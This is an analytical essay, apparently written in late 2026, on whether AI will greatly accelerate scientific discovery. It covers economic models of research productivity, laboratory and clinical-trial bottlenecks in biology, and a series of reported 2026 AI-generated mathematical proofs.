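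*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a forum post, similarly argues that as ideas have become harder to find, we have also become better at finding them and put more people to work on them, and that progress has sped up over the long run. That is true, but much of the acceleration came from having more people, so this history doesn't show that better tools alone could keep up with the growing difficulty.

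Coey suggests that AI could make earlier work easier to find and recombine, and help researchers search more efficiently. In the equation, these changes would lower β and raise λ, rather than only increase effort. For example, if β fell from 2.4 to 1.2 and λ stayed at 0.75, effort that grew by 4 per cent a year would eventually sustain twice the rate of progress. Someone who thinks AI will speed up science because it is good at culture should expect changes of this kind. The existing estimates all describe human researchers, so they can't be used to work out how large these changes would be.

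The equation also treats knowledge as a single quantity, which leaves out variety. In the virtual remedy experiment, the fully connected groups improved faster at first but then got stuck, because their members had all followed the same path. Two research communities could have the same *A* and *S* while only one had the separate lines of work needed for the next discovery.

Knowledge also cannot be lost in this equation. Once someone has found an idea, everyone can use it from then on. In Henrich's model, by contrast, skills fade unless enough people learn them well. The economists' assumption is reasonable for published results, but less so for a laboratory's know-how, which can be lost when its best technician retires.

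The constant *c* includes the effects of institutions such as journals, funding agencies and patent offices. Better institutions would raise *c*, and AI could help by checking results or matching researchers with problems. AI could also lower *c*, for instance if reviewers received far more papers than they could read. The calculations above assume that *c* stays the same while the amount of research grows ten-million-fold, which seems unlikely.

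The equation has no separate term for intelligence either. Economists count a better researcher as multiple ordinary ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, so Kolmogorov might count as several hundred ordinary mathematicians. The intelligence view and the culture view disagree in large part about whether several hundred ordinary mathematicians could have done what Kolmogorov did.

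## Laboratory science: how far can reasoning replace experiment?

The mathematician Kolmogorov could do most of his work with pen and paper. Biologists need cells, animals and patients, which don't grow, breed or recover faster when the biologist is more intelligent. For AI to produce a century of laboratory discoveries in a decade, better reasoning would have to make up for much of the time spent waiting for them.

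### Kelly and "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. Experiments produce contradictory results, which require more experiments, and in biology these take days, months or years because thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

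Kelly argues that simulation does not get around this, because a simulation runs faster than the real process only by leaving something out, and somebody has to check it against the real process at that process's own pace. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does.

That is probably right, but many useful predictions require far less than a complete simulation. AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes researchers had already worked out, and it predicts the shapes of others directly, without tracking each atom as the protein folds. It can skip most of the physics only because people had spent decades measuring protein shapes.

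Kelly also expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, partly by asking questions that no human would ask. He denies only that the results would be instant. His objection is a good one against the idea that a superintelligence could solve advanced manufacturing by reasoning alone, but it has little bearing on whether a tenfold speed-up is possible.

### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts most of Kelly's premises and tries to work out how much they matter. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. He then asks what would hold it back, as a shortage of planes holds back an air force with plenty of pilots. He lists five things:

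- Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even an extremely powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- People impose constraints, such as legal requirements for clinical trials.
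- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how little energy a computation can use.

Amodei thinks AI would run into these limits straight away but would find ways round many of them over time. For instance, it couldn't make a mouse age faster, but it might develop a test on cells in a dish that made the mouse unnecessary. With less waiting, a project that had been one-fifth waiting could speed up more than fivefold.

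### Why he expects a century of biology in a decade

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from a bacterial immune system. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests they come from skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Most don't depend on one another, so AIs could work on many at once.

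Suppose these discoveries account for half of biology's progress and AI makes them ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace. Biology would then move 5.5 times as fast, and a decade would bring 55 years of progress, close to the bottom of Amodei's range of 50 to 100 years. Getting near the top would require almost everything else in biology to speed up too. Amodei expects this because he thinks the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries.

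CRISPR, his main example of a late discovery, supports him less than it seems to. He says people had known about it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But in the 1980s researchers had seen only an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They worked out that it was part of an immune system in the mid-2000s, once they had sequenced enough DNA to notice that pieces of the pattern matched viruses. A lack of data may therefore explain much of the delay. Using the discovery took time too. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could cut chosen DNA with CRISPR, but regulators did not approve a treatment based on it until late 2023.

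The evidence from repeated success is also ambiguous. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better equipment and stronger students, all of which make a second discovery more likely.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. Both would require progress at roughly a hundred times the normal rate or more. The longer period matters because research takes a certain number of successive rounds of experiments, however clever the experimenter. Ten years leaves time for several rounds, while one year may not. With enough time for those rounds, laboratories can run many lines of research in parallel.

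### The prediction in 2026

Amodei has since made the claim more boldly. In August 2026 he wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in "~5-10 years", according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. In an investor video that Anthropic released on 10 November, before its shares went on sale, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

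The 2024 essay was more cautious. It counted its five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, and it allowed that some rare cancers might persist. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for another year or two. Adding that to the five to ten years gives six to twelve, so "less than a decade" leaves little room for delay. In July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

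Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, calls such predictions "complete BS". His evidence, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*, is that none of about 50 AI companies, across 10,000 compounds, had independently produced a working drug. That is a fair description of the record so far, but it is weaker evidence about powerful AI, since most of those compounds presumably came from much less capable systems.

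### How much can an AI learn from old results?

One way to avoid waiting for new experiments is to learn more from past ones. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) starts from research on human expertise. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good because they soon find out whether they were right. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers get much less useful feedback and improve far less with experience. An AI would need feedback too, which seems to tie it to the pace of the outside world.

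Sotala replies that feedback can come from records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess a grandmaster's next move, look it up and try to understand what they missed. An AI could do the same with a vast number of records at once. Sotala thinks it could master mathematics and software security this way, and learn a lot about human behaviour from what people post online. He concludes that we can't rule out an AI becoming a major power within days or weeks.

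But that conclusion is about an AI that concentrates on whatever is easiest to learn. Sotala thinks physics would probably need new experiments, and much of biology seems to need them too. Old records can show whether a guess was right only if someone has already run the relevant experiment and written down the result. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes biomedical data trapped in notebooks and on floppy disks, often with important variables missing. Other data was impossible to collect. For example, measuring what is in a cell kills the cell, so researchers can't measure the same tumour cell again a month later.

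An AI can still use existing records to predict things no one has measured, if the new cases are enough like the old ones. Proteins are a good example, since the same chemistry governs all of them. Drugs that work in a new way are much harder to predict.

The work of the astronomer Johannes Kepler shows that reasoning can shorten only part of research. As the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel, Kepler began with a beautiful theory in which the five regular solids, such as the cube, fitted exactly between the orbits of the six known planets. To test it, he needed Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times as precise as any before them. Brahe gave him only a little of the data at a time, and Kepler eventually stole the rest. The data showed that the theory was wrong by about 10 per cent. After years of further work, Kepler found that the orbits were ellipses.

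An AI with Brahe's data could probably work out in minutes that planets move in ellipses, but it could not have produced the data, which took decades of observation. Tao doubts that coming up with hypotheses is still the bottleneck in science, and says ideas without an equal amount of checking are "slop".

Checking a theory can also take far longer than one career. Copernicus's model at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. It also implied that nearby stars should seem to shift slightly as the Earth goes round the sun, but the shift was too small for existing instruments, and nobody measured it until 1838, almost 300 years after Copernicus published. A superintelligence in 1543 might well have judged that he was right, and might even have invented the telescope, but someone would still have had to build one good enough to measure the shift.

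### One drug, from target to approval

Take a drug for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones and mainly affects women after the menopause. The table shows where the time goes.

| Step | What takes the time | What AI has done or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target in the body | Finding out what drives the disease | Already speeds up analysis, but choosing the right target is still the hardest problem |
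| Design a molecule | Making and screening candidates | Has already reduced the number to screen for some types of drug |
| Test it in cells and animals | Cells and animals respond at their own pace | Could replace some safety tests with predictions |
| Early human trials | Recruiting people and watching for side effects | Could improve doses and recruitment |
| Large human trial | Waiting three to five years for enough fractures | Could shorten it if drugs work much better or an earlier sign can stand in for fractures |
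| Approval | Regulators' judgement | Already helps to draft the paperwork |

Human trials of a drug take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, estimates that the whole process of developing a drug takes about 12 years. He divides the delays into waiting for information, waiting for operations and waiting for biology, The Decoder reports in *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. The first two make up about 40 per cent of the total, or 4.8 years, and he expects AI to cut the 12 years to seven or eight. That would mean eliminating nearly all the delay that doesn't come from biology, and a drug would still arrive only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

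The number of new drugs could grow much more than that. If ten times as many equally good candidates entered trials each year, ten times as many medicines would eventually come out, even if each still took eight years. Narasimhan also thinks the share of candidates that succeed could rise from 8 to 16 per cent, which would double the output. Amodei's prediction relies on this kind of parallel work.

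But parallel trials need patients and money. Teslo says in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a large osteoporosis trial typically enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people and costs $500 million to $1 billion. A hundred more such trials would need at least a million volunteers and $50 to 100 billion, while the big drug companies together spend $150 to 200 billion a year on all research and development.

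Scientists can already predict quite well which osteoporosis drugs will work. Tests on rats without ovaries are so reliable that 83.7 per cent of large osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent for all diseases. The trials are still slow because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Teslo concludes that a trial's chance of success and its length are separate matters, and that Amodei was wrong to suggest that better drugs would shorten trials to a year.

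Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. But they can't show that even a perfect osteoporosis drug works until untreated patients start breaking bones, and a trial must run for five years to detect harm that takes that long to appear.

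Amodei's best example is the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised after nine months. Covid suited a fast trial unusually well, because so many people were catching it that the difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon became clear. Testing whether an ageing drug extends life, by contrast, may take decades.

Better early signs of benefit would shorten the wait, and both Amodei and Teslo want regulators to accept more of them. Bone density is the obvious candidate for osteoporosis. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify it and blames the delay on scattered trial data, weak funding and an opaque process, not a lack of scientific ability. AI could help find such signs for other diseases, but researchers need data from human trials to show that a sign predicts real benefit, and for now those trials run at their usual pace.

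Amodei also wants regulators to prepare standards for accepting simulations in place of some animal tests and for using computer-generated comparison groups in trials. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) sensibly proposes requiring developers to test such models against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models. If only a randomised human trial can settle a question, regulators should still require one.

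### What AI had done in the laboratory by late 2026

AlphaFold remains the clearest success. In 2021 Google DeepMind released predicted shapes for the proteins in the human body. Researchers had worked out about half of these by hand over some 50 years. According to Transformer, this problem was unusually easy to hand to a machine because a large, clean collection of known structures already existed, everyone knew what form the answer should take, and scientists could check it. Cancer has none of these advantages. It is more than 200 diseases, and a cure might be anything from a small molecule to a living cell.

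AI can now design new proteins that work, in addition to predicting the shapes of natural ones. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna's team used AI to design an enzyme that binds and cuts DNA and is unlike any known one. At the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, a method called Germinal designs antibodies with a success rate of up to 22 per cent. Patrick Collison, who co-founded the institute, writes in *Arc Discoveries* that this means screening perhaps a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. At the best rate, a batch of ten would contain at least one success about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.78¹⁰). Collison isn't a neutral judge, but a cut from thousands to dozens greatly reduces the work at this one step.

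Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in 2026 and announced its first discovery on 23 September. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its model Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists." About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases and found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

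Other biologists soon disputed how new the enzyme system was (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Scripps News). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that a biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme at the centre of the system, but Anthropic says Claude seems to have been the first to recognise the repeating DNA around it and an additional protein.

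If both accounts are right, AI took less than six months to reach new results in an area where a human team had been working for years. That is impressive, and it also fits the cultural evolution view, since the data and much of the background knowledge already existed. CRISPR began as a strange repeated DNA sequence that nobody understood, so working out what the new results mean may still take a long time.

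Most measured time savings are for single steps. Anthropic says a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used its science software to find a viral contamination in minutes after his team had missed it for a year. The same software analysed 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and selected 32 for computational screening. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes agents that take on analysis, annotation and coordination at the two institutes, where such work can make projects take years. None of these examples shows how much sooner a whole project would finish.

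As of August 2026, no drug that its makers described as discovered by AI had reached the market. Some enthusiasts credited AI with a Moderna cancer vaccine. Its developers did use older machine-learning methods, but its first human trial began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The lack of an approved drug is weak evidence against AI, because at the usual pace a molecule that an AI designed in 2021 would still be in trials.

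Laboratories also still depend on human hands. Robots can test hundreds of tissue samples in parallel, but Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that they struggle with work that requires many small decisions based on faint signals, such as handling a wriggling mouse pup. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said in an interview published in The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) that automating laboratory work with AI was in its "very early innings" and that real laboratory work would remain the final test in biology for a while.

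The predictions go much further than these results. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that AI could reduce a decade of drug discovery to weeks. That may be possible for finding and designing a molecule, but it can't yet apply to the years of human trials that follow.

### Faster scientists, fewer directions

AI could make individual scientists faster but leave science as a whole with fewer ideas to choose from. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* calls this danger "hypernormal science", in which predictions within existing theories keep improving while scientists get worse at asking entirely new questions.

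In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr thought that bad air caused cholera. He found that people in low-lying parts of London were more likely to die of it and assumed that harmful vapours collected there. But those districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths very well without suggesting that the water was to blame, because his records were about air.

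This is a good argument against relying on systems that only find patterns in a fixed set of data. It is weaker against AI that can decide what to measure next. The physician John Snow gathered evidence against the water by asking which company supplied the houses where people died, and an AI agent could ask the same question. It is harder to know which unpopular idea is worth pursuing. Einstein's theory of relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory at first explained the known measurements about equally well. A system that scored theories only by their fit to those measurements would have had no basis for preferring Einstein's, which later proved far more fruitful.

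Research on cultural evolution suggests that discovery could slow if thousands of laboratories ask the same few AI models what to try next. The laboratories could behave like the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game, which got stuck because everyone followed the same path. This could happen even if the laboratories' scientists never talked to each other. Amodei's forecast is vulnerable to this problem, because AIs can make ten times as many major discoveries only if they explore different ideas.

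Investors' preference for short trials can also narrow research. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research investment than solid tumours. Trials for blood cancers were shorter because regulators accepted early signs of benefit in about 92 per cent of approvals, compared with about half for solid tumours. If AI speeds up everything except the wait for patients' results, that wait will take up a larger share of a drug's development time, and investors may have even more reason to choose diseases with short trials.

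AI also helps most in fields that already have plenty of data, which could draw scientists away from other fields. But Jory Bell of the investment firm Playground Global told Transformer that he now tends to favour companies that have found a new way to create a data set where none exists.

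## AI results in mathematics and theoretical computer science

Work in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and can't do efficiently, is nearly all thinking. Kepler needed Brahe's measurements to find that planets move in ellipses, but researchers in these fields don't have to wait for observations. If individual reasoning ability is what limits discovery, as the intelligence view holds, a large increase in it should produce results here first.

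People can also check the results quickly. Many of the 2026 proofs came in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. Writing such proofs used to be slow. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the famous early projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. AI now writes most of the details, although people still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they wanted to prove.

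Research in mathematics and theoretical computer science doesn't depend on laboratory experiments, so AI results in these fields show how much more a better reasoner can get out of existing written knowledge. They don't show what it could do without that knowledge, because the models learned from centuries of written mathematics.

### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows no faster than *n* to a power that approaches 1 as *n* increases. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. The model found arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

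According to Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that this amount can be 0.014. If the number of pairs followed the formula exactly, the number of pairs per point would double only when the number of points grew by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. Even an amount this small disproves the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed amount.

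The paper has no human authors. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that one person at OpenAI ran the model and two others verified the proof, and outside mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers also checked it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

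The Jacobian conjecture fell on 20 July. It concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. Suppose that near every point such a rule can be reversed, and that a measure of how it stretches small volumes, the Jacobian determinant, is the same everywhere and not zero. According to the conjecture, the rule can then be reversed as a whole, so it never turns two different inputs into the same output. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, which Baez (2026) wrote out:

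F(x, y, z) = (y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y)

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, for example, xy + 1 and 3xy + 4 both equal −1/2, so the first output coordinate is 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4.

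Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a different proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. The conjecture had stood for 87 years and was so well known as an open problem that when Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, told an AI about the counterexample, the AI at first rejected it.

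### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluids can break down. Its system built a flow that becomes infinite in finite time. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress that he and Alpöge had made on related equations, based on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started.

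OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger, with 372 results from a single internal model. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and used roughly three hours of computing for each one solved. Navier–Stokes, by contrast, had taken about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large sets of simple equations of which 99 per cent can be true at once. According to the conjecture, finding values that make even 1 per cent of them true is as hard as the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check. This proof came with a Lean version, but some of the others did not, and a sign error invalidated one partial result on the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem.

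On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which two computer scientists proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition has a form like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

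Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Apart from a constant, the exponent is *n* multiplied by log log *n* / √(log *n*), a fraction that eventually falls below any fixed *c*. The fraction falls very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 at 65,536 variables and reaches one half only at about 10⁷⁷. The result therefore matters for theory, and Fortnow expects no version of the method to ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles. Anthropic says its model found the core of Anthropic's method on 16 October with no human input.

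Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out, all lie on a single line. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks of work in which Alpöge steered the search while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Alpöge said that Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

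The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A day later, two groups of Lean specialists confirmed that the files compiled, that the theorem stated in them matched Riemann's hypothesis, and that the proof used no extra assumptions. Several independent checking programs gave the same result. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, which Jonathan Keating of Oxford calls vastly more important.

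Three days after that, both companies proved that VP and VNP are different. This conjecture from the 1970s concerns two ways of combining the entries in a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them minus signs, and the resulting cancellations make it quick to compute. The companies showed that the permanent cannot be computed with a comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications.

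Also on 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods either used random choices or were slower by a factor so small that it would hardly matter in practice. In a statement quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the three say that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas, and that they verified, simplified and clarified them.

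### How much faster?

| Problem | Years open | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 80 | Sawin's exponent appeared in OpenAI's own announcement |
| Jacobian conjecture | 87 | Terence Tao published an explanation the next day |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 24 | Mathematicians gave talks on the proof after about three weeks |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 27 | Two people posted simpler proofs within two days |
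| Riemann hypothesis | 167 | Specialists certified the code in a day, but nobody could yet explain the proof |

The ratio of 167 years to six weeks, about 1,450, isn't a sensible measure of the speed-up for the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody worked on it continuously for 167 years, and Claude began with almost everything mathematicians had learned in that time.

The October release is more informative because we know roughly how often the model failed. If it spent three hours on each of 4,000 problems, it used 12,000 hours for 372 solutions, or about 32 hours per solution. Communities had spent years on some of these problems. However, the model failed on about nine in ten of the 4,000, and those are presumably harder on average, so we can't assume that another 32 hours each would solve them.

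All 4,000 were also problems that somebody had already stated precisely, so the release doesn't measure the ability to choose what to ask, which is a large part of mathematics. That matters to anyone who, like Patel, takes progress in mathematics as a guide to AI research.

People quickly improved some of the results. A month after the first announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a further simplification of the October refutation. But Hindustan Times reports that Claude's explanation of the Riemann proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge decided not to release it. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand all of the proof's arguments.

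On the culture view, this should slow progress, since a new idea adds little to a field until other people can learn and build on it. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told AFP that when people solve a problem they also share their thought process, which is often worth more than the solution (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026)). He expects AI to do most of the solving and people to do the verifying and explaining, though only "until next year".

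But AI systems may not have to wait for people to catch up. The October release included a new method for multiplying large tables of numbers, in which the number of steps grows as the table's width to the power 9/4. On 24 November, seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent, while mathematicians were still working through the October papers. Since the late 1960s, people had wondered how low the exponent could go, and many experts had expected the answer to be 2.

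### New ideas or old ones put together?

One reading of these results is that greater reasoning ability made them possible in 2026. Mathematicians had access to the same literature and more time, but decades of shared effort had not produced these proofs.

On the other reading, the models depended on the collective work. Tao calls the opportunity a "deductive overhang", a stock of results that followed from what people already knew but that nobody had deduced. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, draws a related distinction between solving problems and theory building, the mathematicians' term for building new concepts. A simple example of theory building is the invention of negative numbers, which gave meaning to subtracting three from two.

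In September and October the models' proofs often relied on familiar ideas. OpenAI's release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Keating found that it used many things people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. This gives some support to both the case from cultural evolution, since mathematicians already shared the ideas, and the case from intelligence, since combining them took more mental capacity than anyone had applied.

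Navier–Stokes fits the culture view best. Buckmaster and Alpöge were making progress on closely related problems when OpenAI announced its solution, as we would expect if the necessary ideas were already circulating. On one day both companies also released refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and on another both released proofs that VP and VNP differ. That looks like multiple invention, but the timing is weak evidence of it, because a company with an unpublished proof has a strong incentive to post it as soon as its rival posts one.

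The two VP proofs use similar techniques. They first compress the problem, in a way that Aaronson calls highly nontrivial, and then use diagonalisation, a method from the nineteenth century. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that mathematicians had built largely to answer a question these proofs also settle. That collective effort may have drawn people away from a more direct route, much as the fully connected groups in the remedy game all followed one path.

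Other proofs look less like recombination. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. When she first read OpenAI's proof, she found a new way of encoding information that she described as "alien craziness". After studying it for three weeks with colleagues and an AI, she called it "Hadamard with a noise test". Hadamard codes are standard tools, so the construction was partly familiar, but she still regards it as the innovation in the proof.

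The Jacobian counterexample is harder to classify. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao notes that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was very unlikely to find it. Something must have guided the search. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

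The Riemann proof ought to be the best test, since many researchers thought a proof would require new theory. Keating's first impression was that the proof used completely different ingredients from the quasi-Riemann proof. Tao thought it drew on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, and another number theorist said it contained practically all the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough.

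If the number theorist is right, the proof relied very heavily on inherited knowledge. It also required mastering 50 years of number theory well enough to use all of it in one argument, which no person can do. Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge limits people in this way. So the evidence so far suggests that human culture supplied most of the ideas and machine ability removed the limit on how many could be combined. This fits poorly with the strict culture view, on which greater ability brings the next result only slightly sooner. It also doesn't support the idea that a reasoner could do without inherited knowledge.

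The two readings differ more about the future. If the models are mainly using up an overhang, discovery could slow once they have deduced what follows readily from existing ideas, unless they can also build new concepts. But each proof adds material to combine, which may replenish the overhang. One test would be to give the same model new open problems every few months and see whether its success rate falls below October's one in ten.

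### Aaronson, Fortnow and P versus NP

The best-known open problem is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 friendships, which a computer does almost instantly, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one. Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that no fast method exists (P ≠ NP), but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it.

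In October, Aaronson took some comfort from the absence of P versus NP among the 372 results, but by 25 November he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). P ≠ NP is a claim that no fast method exists for certain problems. Proving such a claim means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and people had made very little progress on proofs of this kind. Aaronson was impressed that AI produced three in two days, on the permanent, matrix multiplication, and the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. He had never expected the matrix result to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

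He keeps this separate from his confidence that P ≠ NP is true. His confidence fell from 97 to 95 per cent when the Exponential Time Hypothesis failed, because 3-SAT had turned out to be easier than most experts believed. It rose to 96 per cent after the proof about VP and VNP.

In June, Fortnow asked in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) whether an AI proof might be near, and on 3 December he told readers not to expect one soon. He sees no good approach and stands by an old prediction that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". His reason, given in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), is that the problem needs new techniques and AI won't come up with them on its own.

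His record on AI is a reason for some doubt. In 2022 he thought it would be a long time before an AI could fill in the details of one of his papers and verify the proof. He now admits he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. Moshkovitz's account of the Unique Games proof is also evidence that a model can invent at least a modest new technique. But P versus NP has resisted every attempt, and theorists have proved that several broad families of argument can't settle it. Diagonalisation avoids one of these barriers, but not necessarily the others.

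Fortnow's prediction covers the rest of his lifetime, so only a proof could settle the disagreement soon. If AI produced one mostly by combining known methods, the overhang would be larger than almost anyone supposed. If the proof relied on new concepts the AI had developed, it would be direct evidence against Fortnow's view and would weaken the idea that the 2026 results came mainly from using up existing knowledge.

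## AI research on AI, and forecasts of the pace

AI research matters to this debate for two reasons. AI is starting to do this research, as it has started to do mathematics, and faster progress in it would give every other science more capable AI sooner. If an AI found a better way to train AI, developers could use it to build a more capable system, whereas proving P ≠ NP would not make an AI much better at other work. Good's intelligence explosion would also have to begin with AI research.

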